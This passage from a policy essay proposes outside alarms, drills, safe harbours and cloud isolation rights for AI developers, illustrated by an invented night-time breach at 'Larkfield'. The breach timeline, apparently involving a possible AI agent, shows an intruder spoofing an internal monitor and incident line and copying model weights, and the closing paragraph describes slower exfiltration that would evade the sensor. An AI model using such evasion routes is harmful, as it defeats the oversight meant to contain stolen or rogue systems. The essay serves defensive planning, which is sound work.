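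Mistaken isolations would still happen. In the earlier example with two detectors, if a tenth of false alarms have a shared cause, a receiver watching 50 developers would mobilise needlessly about twice a year. If a cloud company could be sued for a mistaken isolation, its night engineer would probably call a lawyer before blocking anything. A safe harbour should protect operators from liability when they follow the agreed plan in good faith, and a public or industry fund could compensate customers who lose service.

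Leaks are harder to undo. The bill would exempt confidential company information from public-records requests, but that would not prevent theft or careless disclosure by an employee. A receiver that held detailed logs from every developer would be an attractive target for thieves, so it should keep only what it needs to confirm an alert.

The receiver could be slow, or an intruder could take it over. It should use a different login service from the developers it watches, and automatically send copies of alerts to the second receiver. Regular drills would show whether anyone answers. If a receiver responds on time to 30 unannounced drills in a row, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such alerts. At one drill a month, 30 drills would take two and a half years. Drills should also include the cloud company, because a receiver that answers within a minute is of little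 use if nobody at the company can isolate a machine.

Developers also have reasons to disable the alarm. It costs money, it might interrupt a training run, and its records could help someone suing them. Disconnecting it should set off an alert, and cloud contracts or insurance policies could require the developer to keep it working. A safe harbour could stop plaintiffs from using the alert itself against the company. It should not excuse the conduct that caused the incident, or a reckless developer could gain protection just by installing an alarm.

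### A takeover at night

Larkfield, an invented developer, keeps its training machines in a cloud company's data centre. The cloud company runs an outside network sensor, and a separate firm has issued decoy keys. Alerts go to a national cyber response team, which has an AI specialist on call. Larkfield's contract lets the cloud company isolate the training machines for four hours at the team's request.

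Early one Sunday, an intruder takes over the service that checks Larkfield's logins. Nobody knows yet whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

| Time (a.m.) | What happens at Larkfield | What reaches the receiver | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The intruder gains administrator access | Normal heartbeats | Nobody |
| 2:04 | The intruder changes the internal monitor's settings and locks out the night staff | A false "all well" from the internal monitor | Nobody |
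| 2:11 | The intruder tries several stored keys, including a decoy | A signed alert from the firm that issued the decoy | The duty officer opens a case at the precaution level |
| 2:13 | The intruder searches for model weights | Nothing new | The cloud company saves its records at the officer's request |
| 2:16 | The intruder answers the official incident line | A claim that this is a planned test | The officer finds no approved booking and keeps the case open |
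| 2:21 | A security manager answers a personal mobile and cannot log in | A report that staff have lost access | The officer wakes the AI specialist |
| 2:24 | The intruder starts copying weights from a supposedly offline machine | A second alert, from the network sensor | The officer mobilises the response |
| 2:31 | The copying stops | Confirmation from the cloud company's own records | The cloud engineer has blocked the training machines' outgoing traffic |
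| 2:45 | Two managers begin restoring the login service with recovery keys from a safe | A call from the managers | The specialist helps them look for other affected machines |
| 3:00 | Customers can still use Larkfield's models | The address that received the data, in another country | The receiver contacts that country's cyber response team |

The decoy, the network sensor and the manager's mobile worked because they did not depend on Larkfield's login service. The internal monitor and the incident line did, so the intruder could use both to send reassuring messages.

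The copying lasted seven minutes. At one gigabit a second, the intruder would have taken about 52.5 gigabytes, or about 5% of the weights if they filled 1,000 gigabytes. Without the block, the intruder would have had the whole model by about 4:37.

A government order under the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have helped in those seven minutes. The Secretary would first have had to consult other officials and determine that a covered incident had occurred, and the order would have gone to Larkfield. The contract let the cloud engineer act before anyone knew who the intruder was.

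The four hours run out at 6:31, and the managers may not have finished checking the login service by then. The plan should let the receiver renew the isolation once if two of its staff agree, and require a legal order for anything longer.

A more careful intruder could have copied the weights slowly through an approved software server without triggering the network sensor. The officer would still have had the decoy alert, a test that nobody had booked and a manager who could not log in. The plan should treat that evidence as enough to isolate the machines. If the intruder had also left the decoy alone and not locked anyone out, the receiver would have got only normal heartbeats all night.
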